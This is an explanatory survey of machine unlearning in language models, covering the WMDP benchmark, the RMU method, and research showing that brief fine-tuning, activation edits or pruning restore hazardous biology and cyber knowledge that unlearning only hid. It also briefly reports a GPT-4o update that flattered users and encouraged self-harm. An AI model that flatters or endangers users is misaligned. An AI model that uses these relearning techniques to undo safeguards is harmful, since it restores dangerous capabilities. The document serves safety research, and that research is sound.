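# The cost of relearning hazardous knowledge after machine unlearning, and how it changes with model size

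## What are unlearning and relearning, and why does the cost of relearning matter?

Machine unlearning alters a trained AI model so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. The idea comes from privacy, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) traces its early popularity to data-protection law. Most of the first methods erased single records or facts. More recently, researchers have applied unlearning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to remove whole fields of knowledge, such as what a model has learned about biological weapons or breaking into computers. The knowledge to be removed is called the forget domain, and the knowledge to be kept is called the retain domain.

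Relearning reverses unlearning by training the altered model a little further, so that the lost knowledge returns. The relearning cost is the least training needed to bring the model back to a stated level of performance in the forget domain, measured in steps, tokens, computation or money. For a model that anyone can download, this cost is the only protection that unlearning provides.

### How a language model gets its knowledge

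A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that it uses to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, fragments about as long as a short word. In pretraining, the first and most expensive phase, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each shift is called a step.

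Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller and more selective set of texts. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and a hospital or a hobbyist can use it to adapt a finished model to a new purpose. It also uses far less text than pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their longest fine-tuning attack on these models took 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers have a hard time removing it afterwards.

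### Unlearning and refusal training

The usual safeguard in a commercial chatbot is refusal training. Developers fine-tune the model on dangerous requests paired with polite refusals until it declines similar requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the refusal. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. EleutherAI's blog post accompanying the *Deep Ignorance* paper explains that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber, even if it never refuses a question.

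Ideally, an unlearned model would be indistinguishable from one retrained on the original data minus the forget domain. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) call this the gold standard in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Retraining a large model for every removal is impractical, so post-hoc unlearning changes the finished model's weights instead. A developer who plans ahead can also use data filtering, which removes forget-domain text before pretraining, either as whole documents or as single tokens, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

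A sharper criterion comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Take a fact that nobody could guess, for instance that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and not from 1949. Now suppose history had gone the other way and all the training texts gave 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, the weights that come out of it should look the same in both worlds, apart from random variation. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights before unlearning and U for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

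$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A model can fall well short of this and still get the question wrong, because the date may sit in the weights where ordinary prompts no longer reach it. Deeb and Roger describe such information as hidden, and reserve "removed" for information that is gone.

### Measuring dangerous knowledge without publishing it

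Anyone who wants to test unlearning needs a measure of dangerous knowledge, and a public exam on building weapons would itself be dangerous. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, gets round the problem with questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues assembled 3,668 of them (1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry) at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team threw out any that an expert had flagged as sensitive. With a schoolbook question in place of a real one, the format looks like this:

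> The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology.
>
> Which part of a plant cell carries out photosynthesis?
>
> A. Nucleus
> B. Chloroplast
> C. Cell wall
> D. Vacuole
>
> Answer:

The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters and takes the highest as its answer. The model does not have to write anything, so even one that would refuse in conversation gets a score. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

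A low score is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge, they also tested a model of 7 billion parameters on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. It scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that the proxy works, though it comes from a single small model.

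### RMU, step by step

Li and colleagues published WMDP together with an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, picks one layer in the model being updated, and draws a random direction **u** that stays fixed during training. Training then uses two kinds of text at once.

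On forget-domain text (for biology, a collection of research papers), the forget term penalises the distance between the updated model's activations and a long vector in the random direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]$$

Here *L* is the number of tokens in the passage *x*, *M*(*t*) is the activation at token *t*, and *c* sets the length of the target. Lowering this term moves the activations towards a target unrelated to biology. The activations' size mattered more than their direction, because once activations in an early layer grow large enough, the later layers can no longer process them properly.

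On ordinary text, for which the team used Wikipedia articles, the retain term penalises any drift away from the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

RMU minimises the sum, with a factor α that sets how heavily drift counts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

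The procedure takes a few hundred steps and changes weights in only three adjacent layers. Its settings do not carry over from one model to the next. Li and colleagues set *c* to 6.5 for a model with 7 billion parameters and to 300 for one with 34 billion. A later variant, Adaptive RMU, ties the length of the target to the size of the original model's activations (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025).

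The table shows the percent accuracy of three models before and after RMU. MMLU is a general exam that covers 57 subjects and is used here as a proxy for the retain domain.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

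After unlearning, accuracy on hazardous questions falls most of the way to chance, while general knowledge hardly changes. However, accuracy can also fall sharply in related subjects that have many harmless uses. Zephyr-7B dropped from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, though only from 68.1% to 63.2% in college biology. When prompted about the topics it was trained to forget, an RMU model produces gibberish rather than a refusal, typically a few stray letters and words in a loop. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 rounds on the original model, but the RMU version was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

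A low benchmark score cannot show whether a model has lost knowledge or only learned to withhold it. Łucki and colleagues compared two modified versions of Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on WMDP biology in their set-up before modification. The RMU version, which had supposedly lost the knowledge, scored 29.9%, and a version they had trained to refuse questions on the same topics scored 27.9%. Telling the two apart requires trying to get the knowledge back.

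### What changes when anyone can download the weights

Li and colleagues designed RMU with closed models in mind, which a company keeps on its own servers and lets customers use only through an interface it controls. The provider can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning, just before deploying the model, and customers never have access to the weights. Li and colleagues wrote that their approach does not address relearning in open models, and in their own trial, fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored the performance that unlearning had removed.

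*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Anyone who has the weights can switch off any filter that came with them, fine-tune the model on any data and share the result. The developer cannot take the model back. In 2025, after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

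They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make this difficult. The value of an open-weight safeguard therefore depends on how hard it is to undo for the people one is worried about. The computing required may be trivial, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training text could be harder to obtain. EleutherAI hopes that resistance to fine-tuning will be enough against "data-scarce actors", but does not expect filtering to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data. It is still unclear whether a lack of data actually limits attackers.

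The models that people can download are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a general capability index and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison leaves out models that laboratories have not released, so the lag behind the true frontier may be longer. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with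 private questions.

Downloadable models trail closed models by only a few months, and the closed models already cause concern. O'Brien and colleagues recount that Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or produce weapons of mass destruction. At the lags that Raschka and Epoch AI report, downloadable models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4 in general capability, though a general index does not measure how well a model can help someone obtain or produce such weapons.

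### Why model size matters

Researchers do most of their relearning experiments on small models because they have to train and attack each one many times, but the worry is about large models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists open-weight releases from early 2026, including Arcee AI's Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, and Ant Group's Ling 2.5, with a trillion. Ling 2.5 is about 145 times as large as the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

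Compute-optimal training, which aims for the best model from a fixed computing budget, uses roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so a model ten times as large is trained on ten times as much text. If an attacker needed 100 million tokens for relearning at every model size, those tokens would be a smaller fraction of a larger model's original training data.

The cost of relearning could rise or fall with model size. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so relearning should take fewer tokens, but each token takes more computation. Larger models also have more to recover. Before unlearning, Yi-34B answered 75.3% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 63.7% for Zephyr-7B, and RMU reduced both to about 31%. An attacker who restored Yi-34B in full would have to recover more, but would end up with a more knowledgeable model.

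## How is the cost of relearning measured?

Someone who attacks an unlearned model can choose the training text, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights) and much else. The best of these choices determines the relearning cost. Let *a* stand for one complete plan of attack, *A* for all the plans open to the attacker, and θ<sub>a,D</sub> for the weights after *D* tokens of fine-tuning under plan *a*. The cost of relearning from the unlearned weights θ is then

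$$C(\theta)=\min_{a\in A}\ \min\{D:\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta_{a,D})\le\tau\}$$

where the loss is measured on forget-domain text that the attacker did not train on, and τ is the threshold that counts as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, come close to this definition in practice. They pretrain models with most medical text left out and fine-tune them on medical papers from the PubMed archive. They then count the tokens that each model needs to reach a set loss, using whichever learning rate and schedule get it there soonest.

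To get a number from the formula, the researcher must first pick a unit, a threshold, a set of attacks and a way of testing the model. Each choice affects the result, and changing the unit alone can reverse a trend.

### From tokens to money

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 20 billion tokens, relearns its forget domain after 1 million tokens of fine-tuning. If each passage is 1,000 tokens long and the attacker never repeats one, the attack uses 1,000 examples. The number of steps depends on the batch size; at 40,960 tokens per step, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the attack takes 25 steps. The pretraining share, which is fine-tuning tokens divided by pretraining tokens, is 0.005%.

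Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 10⁹ parameters on 10⁶ tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the attack takes 15 seconds and costs just over a cent.

Now suppose that a model ten times as large, pretrained on ten times as much text, also needs 1 million tokens.

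| Unit | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | 1 million | 1 million |
| Examples of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps of 40,960 tokens | 25 | 25 |
| Pretraining share | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| Operations | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Money | 1.25 cents | 12.5 cents |

One could report the same pair of results as no change in cost, a tenfold fall or a tenfold rise, depending on the unit. A claim that the cost of relearning falls with model size therefore means little without the unit.

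The right unit depends on what the attacker is short of. If suitable text is scarce, the number of different examples matters most, since the attacker can train on each one repeatedly. The attack in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), for instance, goes through 50 documents five times, so the model processes five times as much text as the attacker had to find. The price of computation also leaves out the work of preparing the text. It leaves out failed attempts too, because the formula counts only the best run. In the invented case, someone who needed 20 runs to find the best one would pay 25 cents instead of 1.25 cents, which is still trivial.

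### What counts as recovery

Parity sets the threshold at the loss of an untreated model of the same size. Glarou and Jaggi trained their untreated model for the same number of steps as the others, but on all the text, including medicine. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also uses parity. Parity is a sensible standard for comparing sizes because the target becomes more demanding as models grow, so each model has to recover what it would otherwise have known. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a small model at parity may still know too little to help anyone, and a large one may become useful well before reaching parity.

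A fixed accuracy threshold, say 60% on the WMDP biology questions, is closer to what a safety team wants to know. But small models may never reach it however long the attacker trains them, which leaves no finite cost to compare. The choice of threshold also matters. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an older measure called relearn time, the number of epochs (complete passes through the forget data) that a model needs to regain its original accuracy. An unlearned model can recover much of that accuracy quickly and the rest slowly. Its relearn time would then make it look resistant, even though an attacker could have stopped much earlier with most of the knowledge.

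Other researchers fix the fine-tuning budget and measure how much knowledge the model regains. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, fine-tune every model on the same 512 passages, about half a million tokens, and keep the version with the lowest loss on held-out text. This is simpler than searching for a threshold, and it gives a result even for models that never reach parity. However, the fixed budget represents a limited attacker, and Roland and colleagues expect that a much larger one would teach part of the knowledge even to models that had never trained on the forget domain.

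A fixed token budget for relearning makes it hard to compare models of different sizes. Roland and colleagues' models range from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with pretraining data scaled in proportion. At 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, a budget of half a million tokens is 0.05% of the smallest model's pretraining data and 0.0005% of the largest's. If the largest model recovers less knowledge, it may be harder to attack, or it may have received too little relearning data, since its share relative to pretraining was a hundredth of the smallest model's.

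Fixed-budget results also depend on each model's accuracy before the attack. Suppose unlearning takes one model down to 30% accuracy and another to 40%, and the same attack brings both to 50%. The first regains 20 points and the second only 10, but the attacker ends up with equally capable models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saves each model after every epoch of unlearning, attacks all the saved versions, and compares those that started from nearly the same accuracy.

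Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, do without a threshold altogether. They note that earlier researchers timed relearning in seconds, and propose adding up the error that remains at each step of the relearning run:

$$\text{RCD}_K=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi(\theta^{*})\right]$$

Here Φ is the error on the forget data, θ<sub>t</sub> the weights after *t* steps, and θ* the weights of a model that has fully learned those data. A model that recovers most of its knowledge at once and the rest slowly now correctly gets a low score. But a very high initial error also raises the score. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a model treated with RMU began with a loss of 10.73 on medical text, three times that of a model pretrained on filtered tokens, and then improved steeply within a couple of steps. The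 first few terms of the sum would raise RMU's score, even though the high initial loss hardly delays an attacker.

### The compute ratio

Losses are hard to interpret on their own. If an untreated model has a forget-domain loss of 3.0 and a filtered one has 3.2, it is not obvious whether the filter achieved much. Roland and colleagues translate the gap into training. They record the untreated model's loss about 100 times during pretraining and fit a curve to the results:

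$$L(s)=A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

where *s* is the training step and *A*, *s*₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the data. Turned around, the curve gives the step at which the untreated model had any particular loss ℓ:

$$L^{-1}(\ell)=(A/\ell)^{1/\alpha}-s_0$$

The compute ratio is the training step at which the untreated model predicted forget-domain text about as well as the model under test does, divided by the untreated model's total number of training steps. A ratio of 0.1 means that the untreated model reached that level a tenth of the way through its training.

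With invented constants of α = 0.1 and *s*₀ = 0, and an untreated model that finishes at a loss of 3.0, a loss of 3.2 gives a ratio of (3.0/3.2)¹⁰, or 0.52, and a loss of 3.4 gives 0.29. The first rise of 0.2 is equivalent to losing 48% of the training, and the second to losing a further 24%. Because equal differences in loss can correspond to very different amounts of training, Roland and colleagues prefer the ratio for comparing subjects and model sizes.

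*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports the inverse, a compute slowdown, so a ratio of 0.01 becomes a 100-fold slowdown. Its curve comes from the final losses of untreated models of several sizes, whereas Roland and colleagues follow a single size through training, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.

The compute ratio measures how much forget-domain ability a model lacks, so it is not a relearning cost either. A model with a ratio of 0.1 does not need the other 90% of pretraining to catch up, because an attacker can train on the forget domain alone, while pretraining text also covers other subjects. To measure resistance, Roland and colleagues calculate the ratio again after their fixed-budget attack.

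### Relearning and learning for the first time

A model that reaches the threshold after a million tokens may have recovered knowledge that was still in its weights, or it may have learned the subject from scratch because the subject was easy. Deeb and Roger identify this as the main problem with relearning time, since without a reliable baseline it is impossible to tell from the number of steps whether the knowledge had been hidden or removed. The baseline has to be a similar model that never saw the forget data, trained in the same way.

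In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) provide a baseline using harmless questions and answers about fictional authors. Their baseline model, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, learned nine tenths of the material and never saw the rest. Other copies learned everything and then underwent unlearning for the remaining tenth. The unlearning methods were RMU; negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to treat the forget answers as rejected responses; and pruning, which deletes weights that matter more for the forget data than for the retain data. They then fine-tuned all the models on the full set and tracked extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the forget material a model can reproduce.

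| Epochs of fine-tuning | Never saw the data | RMU | NPO | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model reproduced even less of the forget material than the model that had never seen it. After one epoch it had overtaken the level that the baseline would take ten epochs to reach. The difference can be expressed as savings, the proportion of the training that earlier exposure makes unnecessary:

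$$S=1-\frac{C(\text{unlearned model})}{C(\text{model that never saw the data})}$$

At a threshold of 0.365, the savings are more than 90% for RMU, between 50% and 70% for NPO, and less than 50% for pruning. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the savings should be about zero. The survey *Machine Unlearning* describes an index that expresses much the same comparison as a ratio, where a value near 1 indicates effective unlearning and a value far below 1 suggests that information remains.

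Savings can also be negative, meaning that an unlearned model relearns more slowly than one that never learned the material. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with generators retrained from scratch without the forgotten class, giving each 20 examples and 50 updates. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. Slower relearning might reflect a real defence against fine-tuning, but it might also reflect damage, and it is of little use if the model no longer works in the retain domain. The pruned model in Chen and colleagues' experiment started with a general utility score of 0.405, against 0.593 for the baseline, so some of its slowness may come from damage.

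Few researchers include such a baseline for knowledge acquired in pretraining, because it requires a second pretraining run. Glarou and Jaggi instead use a model pretrained on filtered data, and divide every other model's fine-tuning token count by that model's. A result of 2 means a model needs twice as much fine-tuning as the filtered one. This baseline is imperfect because filters miss some forget-domain text. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by training on some facts and testing on unrelated ones. They also found signs that unlearning can look more robust when it is tested on facts taught by fine-tuning, like the ones about fictional authors, than on facts from pretraining.

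### Why a measured cost is an upper bound

The definition takes the minimum over every plan open to the attacker, but a researcher can try only some of them. If the best attack in an experiment needs 1 million tokens, the true cost is at most 1 million tokens. It could be far lower, because no experiment can rule out every untried attack.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, measured relearning depended heavily on the learning rate. After one epoch at a moderate rate, the RMU model's extraction strength rose from 0.035 to 0.461. It reached only 0.047 at half that rate and 0.134 at ten times that rate, where the model's general utility also fell sharply. Anyone who had tested only the lowest or the highest rate might have concluded that RMU resists relearning. The optimiser mattered just as much. At the same learning rate, the score stayed at 0.035 with one optimiser and rose to 0.597 with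 another. Across different mixes of training text, the score after one epoch ranged from 0.037 to 0.461.

They conclude from this that an attack has not tested the unlearned models' robustness if it recovers nothing from any of them. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* attacks every model under the same conditions, with at most 500 steps and no search for better settings. The paper states that a stronger attack would recover more from all of them, and limits its conclusions to how the methods rank at that budget. Even a ranking can depend on the attack if the chosen settings suit one method better than another.

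Comparisons between model sizes also require tuning the attack at each size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the learning rate that reached parity soonest varied more than threefold between sizes, with no steady upward or downward trend. An attack tuned on small models and reused unchanged on large ones could therefore make the cost of relearning appear to grow with size, only because the attack worked less well on the large models. That paper, like Glarou and Jaggi, tunes the learning rate separately for each model, which gives tighter upper bounds on the cost than a single fixed attack would.

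### Loss and multiple-choice accuracy

Loss reflects small changes that accuracy does not. Suppose an attack raises the probability a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question from 5% to 24%, but one wrong answer ends up at 26%. The model still gets the question wrong, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its loss on the correct answer falls from 3.0 to 1.4. This matters most for small models, whose accuracy can stay close to chance whatever they have learned. Glarou and Jaggi therefore measure the loss on the text of the correct answer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses question tests only on its largest models, of 1.8 billion parameters, because smaller ones scored too poorly on them even without filtering.

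Loss on ordinary text has a different weakness, because most words in a medical paper are not medical and a model can lower its loss by learning the style of such papers. Roland and colleagues show in sample sentences that removing a subject raises the loss mainly on a few specialised terms and barely affects the grammatical words around them. To keep style from distorting their results, they include papers on other subjects, processed in the same way, in every model's training text.

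Glarou and Jaggi's experiment may be more exposed to this problem. Their filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters reached parity on PubMed text after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That seems too little text to replace the medical material left out of pretraining, so part of the improvement is probably adaptation to the way medical papers are written. If so, the model reaches parity in loss before parity in knowledge, and the measured cost underestimates the cost of recovering the knowledge.

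Multiple-choice accuracy can also overstate recovery. A 2026 experiment tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered 73.2% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology, raised the RMU version's score from 28.1% to 69.5%. The other five versions improved by 5 to 28 points. One of them also rose from 24.9% to 54.7% on the general MMLU exam, so the fine-tuning had probably repaired the model's general abilities rather than recovered biology knowledge specifically. Another still wrote incoherent text after its score rose.

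The same experiment compared the models' choices with their written explanations, using a different intervention that removes a single direction from the model's activations without fine-tuning. This raised accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9% for the original RMU model and from 34.3% to 57.9% for a variant of RMU. But when the researcher read a small sample of the changed answers, the reasoning supported the correct choice in only 40% of those from the first model and 47% from the second. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the choice, made no sense or failed to support it.

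Even on questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, only 60% to 63% of the explanations held up. The intervention was therefore not the only cause, and unlearning itself seems to have damaged the models' ability to explain what they knew. The researcher found a similar pattern in a smaller check after the mathematics fine-tuning, but knew which model had written each answer. An attacker who needs working explanations may therefore have to train for longer than it takes to reach a multiple-choice threshold.

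## How little fine-tuning brings unlearned knowledge back, and why?

Fine-tuning on five text samples from the forget set can undo most of RMU's effect on a model with 7 billion parameters. Łucki and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 on Zephyr-7B, one of the models that Li and colleagues had used to introduce the method. The fine-tuning raised the RMU version's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

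Five samples can hardly contain the answers to 1,273 questions, but they come from the forget domain. Łucki and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with ten samples from the retain set, which shares no documents with the forget set. They attacked the RMU and refusal-trained versions described earlier and a third version treated with NPO. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP biology.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Before the attack | After 5 forget-set samples | After 10 retain-set samples |
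|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 | 61.6 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning on the ten retain-set samples lowered general accuracy on MMLU by less than 2 points, and fine-tuning on 1,000 fully restored the unlearned knowledge in all three versions. NPO resisted the small attacks best, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by 6 points, compared with 1 point for RMU, so some of its resistance may have come from general damage to the model.

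Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge without fine-tuning. In one experiment, they ran the original and the RMU model on the same text, computed the average difference between their activations at each layer, and removed that direction from the RMU model's activations. Its score rose to 64.7%. In another experiment, they set 0.9% of the RMU model's weights to zero, and it scored 54.0%. Setting weights to zero cannot add knowledge of biology, so the model must still have had that knowledge.

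### Relearning from public text

An attacker may not have any forget-domain text. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried public information instead. They unlearned WMDP material from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B with several methods, including gradient ascent, which trains a model to increase its loss on forget-domain text. For relearning, they used short passages of general background on the subjects of 15 WMDP questions. They had a GPT model write the passages from public articles and made sure that none directly answered a test question.

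Hu and colleagues then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the written replies from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. They also unlearned Zephyr-7B by training only a small set of added weights. The original model had averaged 5.92, three unlearning methods lowered that to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2.

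This test is more demanding than multiple choice because the model must write an answer rather than pick a letter. But the grade depends mostly on relevance. In one published example, the original model's reply began by saying it could not help and still received an 8. Background passages can also help a model infer an answer that the passages do not contain. The results for RMU were also weaker. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but could not get it to complete sentences properly.

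The researchers ran a harmless version of the experiment with the Harry Potter novels. They trained Llama-2-7B on the books, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts that omitted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily", while the relearned model answered "Hermione Granger". Such attacks recovered the missing name more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning.

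### Testing whether the knowledge was hidden or newly taught

Deeb and Roger designed a test that separates recovered knowledge from new learning:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another. One of their collections consists of events of the twentieth century and their dates. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 is no help in dating the release of Pac-Man.
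2. Divide the facts at random into five groups of 157, and apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four of the groups, 628 facts in all.
4. Test it on the fifth group.

Because the facts are independent, fine-tuning on four of the groups doesn't teach the model the answers to the fifth. Any accuracy above chance on the fifth group must therefore come from information that was already in the weights. Fine-tuning on the four groups still helps the attacker because unlearning treated all five in the same way, so training the model to answer some of the questions again can reverse a general tendency to get them wrong.

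Deeb and Roger put the original model through the same fine-tuning and compared the two:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the fifth group after fine-tuning}}$$

They applied this test to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on the retain set. The facts came from the collection of dates, from MMLU and from WMDP. The attack took at most six passes through the 628 questions. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case where unlearning had reduced the model's retain-domain accuracy by no more than 5%.

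Even a model that had lost all the knowledge would have a recovery rate above zero, because guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. If the original model scores 80% on the fifth group, for example, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean that the unlearned model scores 70.4%, which is 83% of the original's lead over guessing.

In the tests on dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until retain-domain accuracy fell to 25%, and the attack still restored most of the forgotten facts. The need to preserve other abilities therefore does not explain why RMU failed to remove them.

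The argument depends on the facts being independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years. A Llama model with no previous exposure to these facts was trained on four of the five groups and scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, which is close to chance. They could not run the same check on historical dates or WMDP, because Llama's pretraining data already covered both. For WMDP, they instead filtered 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785 to remove overlaps.

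The main exception was the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning by gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, roughly what guessing would give if the model had known nearly all the birthdays. After RMU it was still high. In an earlier version of the experiment, some names had appeared twice with different birthdays, and the attack had seemed to succeed against all three methods. Deeb and Roger found the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and correcting them changed the result. They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are less deeply ingrained and easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

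They also built a case in which they knew the facts were hidden. They trained birthdays into the first half of the network until the model got 98% right, then froze that half and changed only the second half to suppress some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect quite selective hiding. However, a method that hid every fact in a different part of the network might still pass the test with all of them intact, so a low recovery rate is weaker evidence of removal than a high one is of hiding.

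### How fast knowledge returns in newer models

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, track recovery step by step in more recent models. They introduce an unlearning method called LOCUS, which tries to change only the parts of a model that matter for the forget domain. The method has three stages:

- Das and Roy write a harmless counterpart to each hazardous prompt and swap activations between the two, to find the components that most affect the hazardous answers.
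- Within those components, they look for directions that distinguish hazardous from harmless prompts, set aside whatever overlaps with general abilities, and remove the rest from the weights.
- They then train for 100 steps to raise the loss on the forget domain. This training changes only 1% of the parameters in the selected components, and avoids directions that would harm general abilities.

Das and Roy compared LOCUS with gradient ascent, gradient difference and a method that, like RMU, alters activations. They attacked each model by fine-tuning it for up to 100 steps on 100 held-out WMDP biology questions. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over three runs, with each original model's score in brackets.

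| Model and unlearning method | 0 steps | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** (64.8) | | | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 38.9 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Gradient difference | 40.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| Activation-based | 42.3 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| LOCUS | 37.8 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 51.2 | 58.4 |
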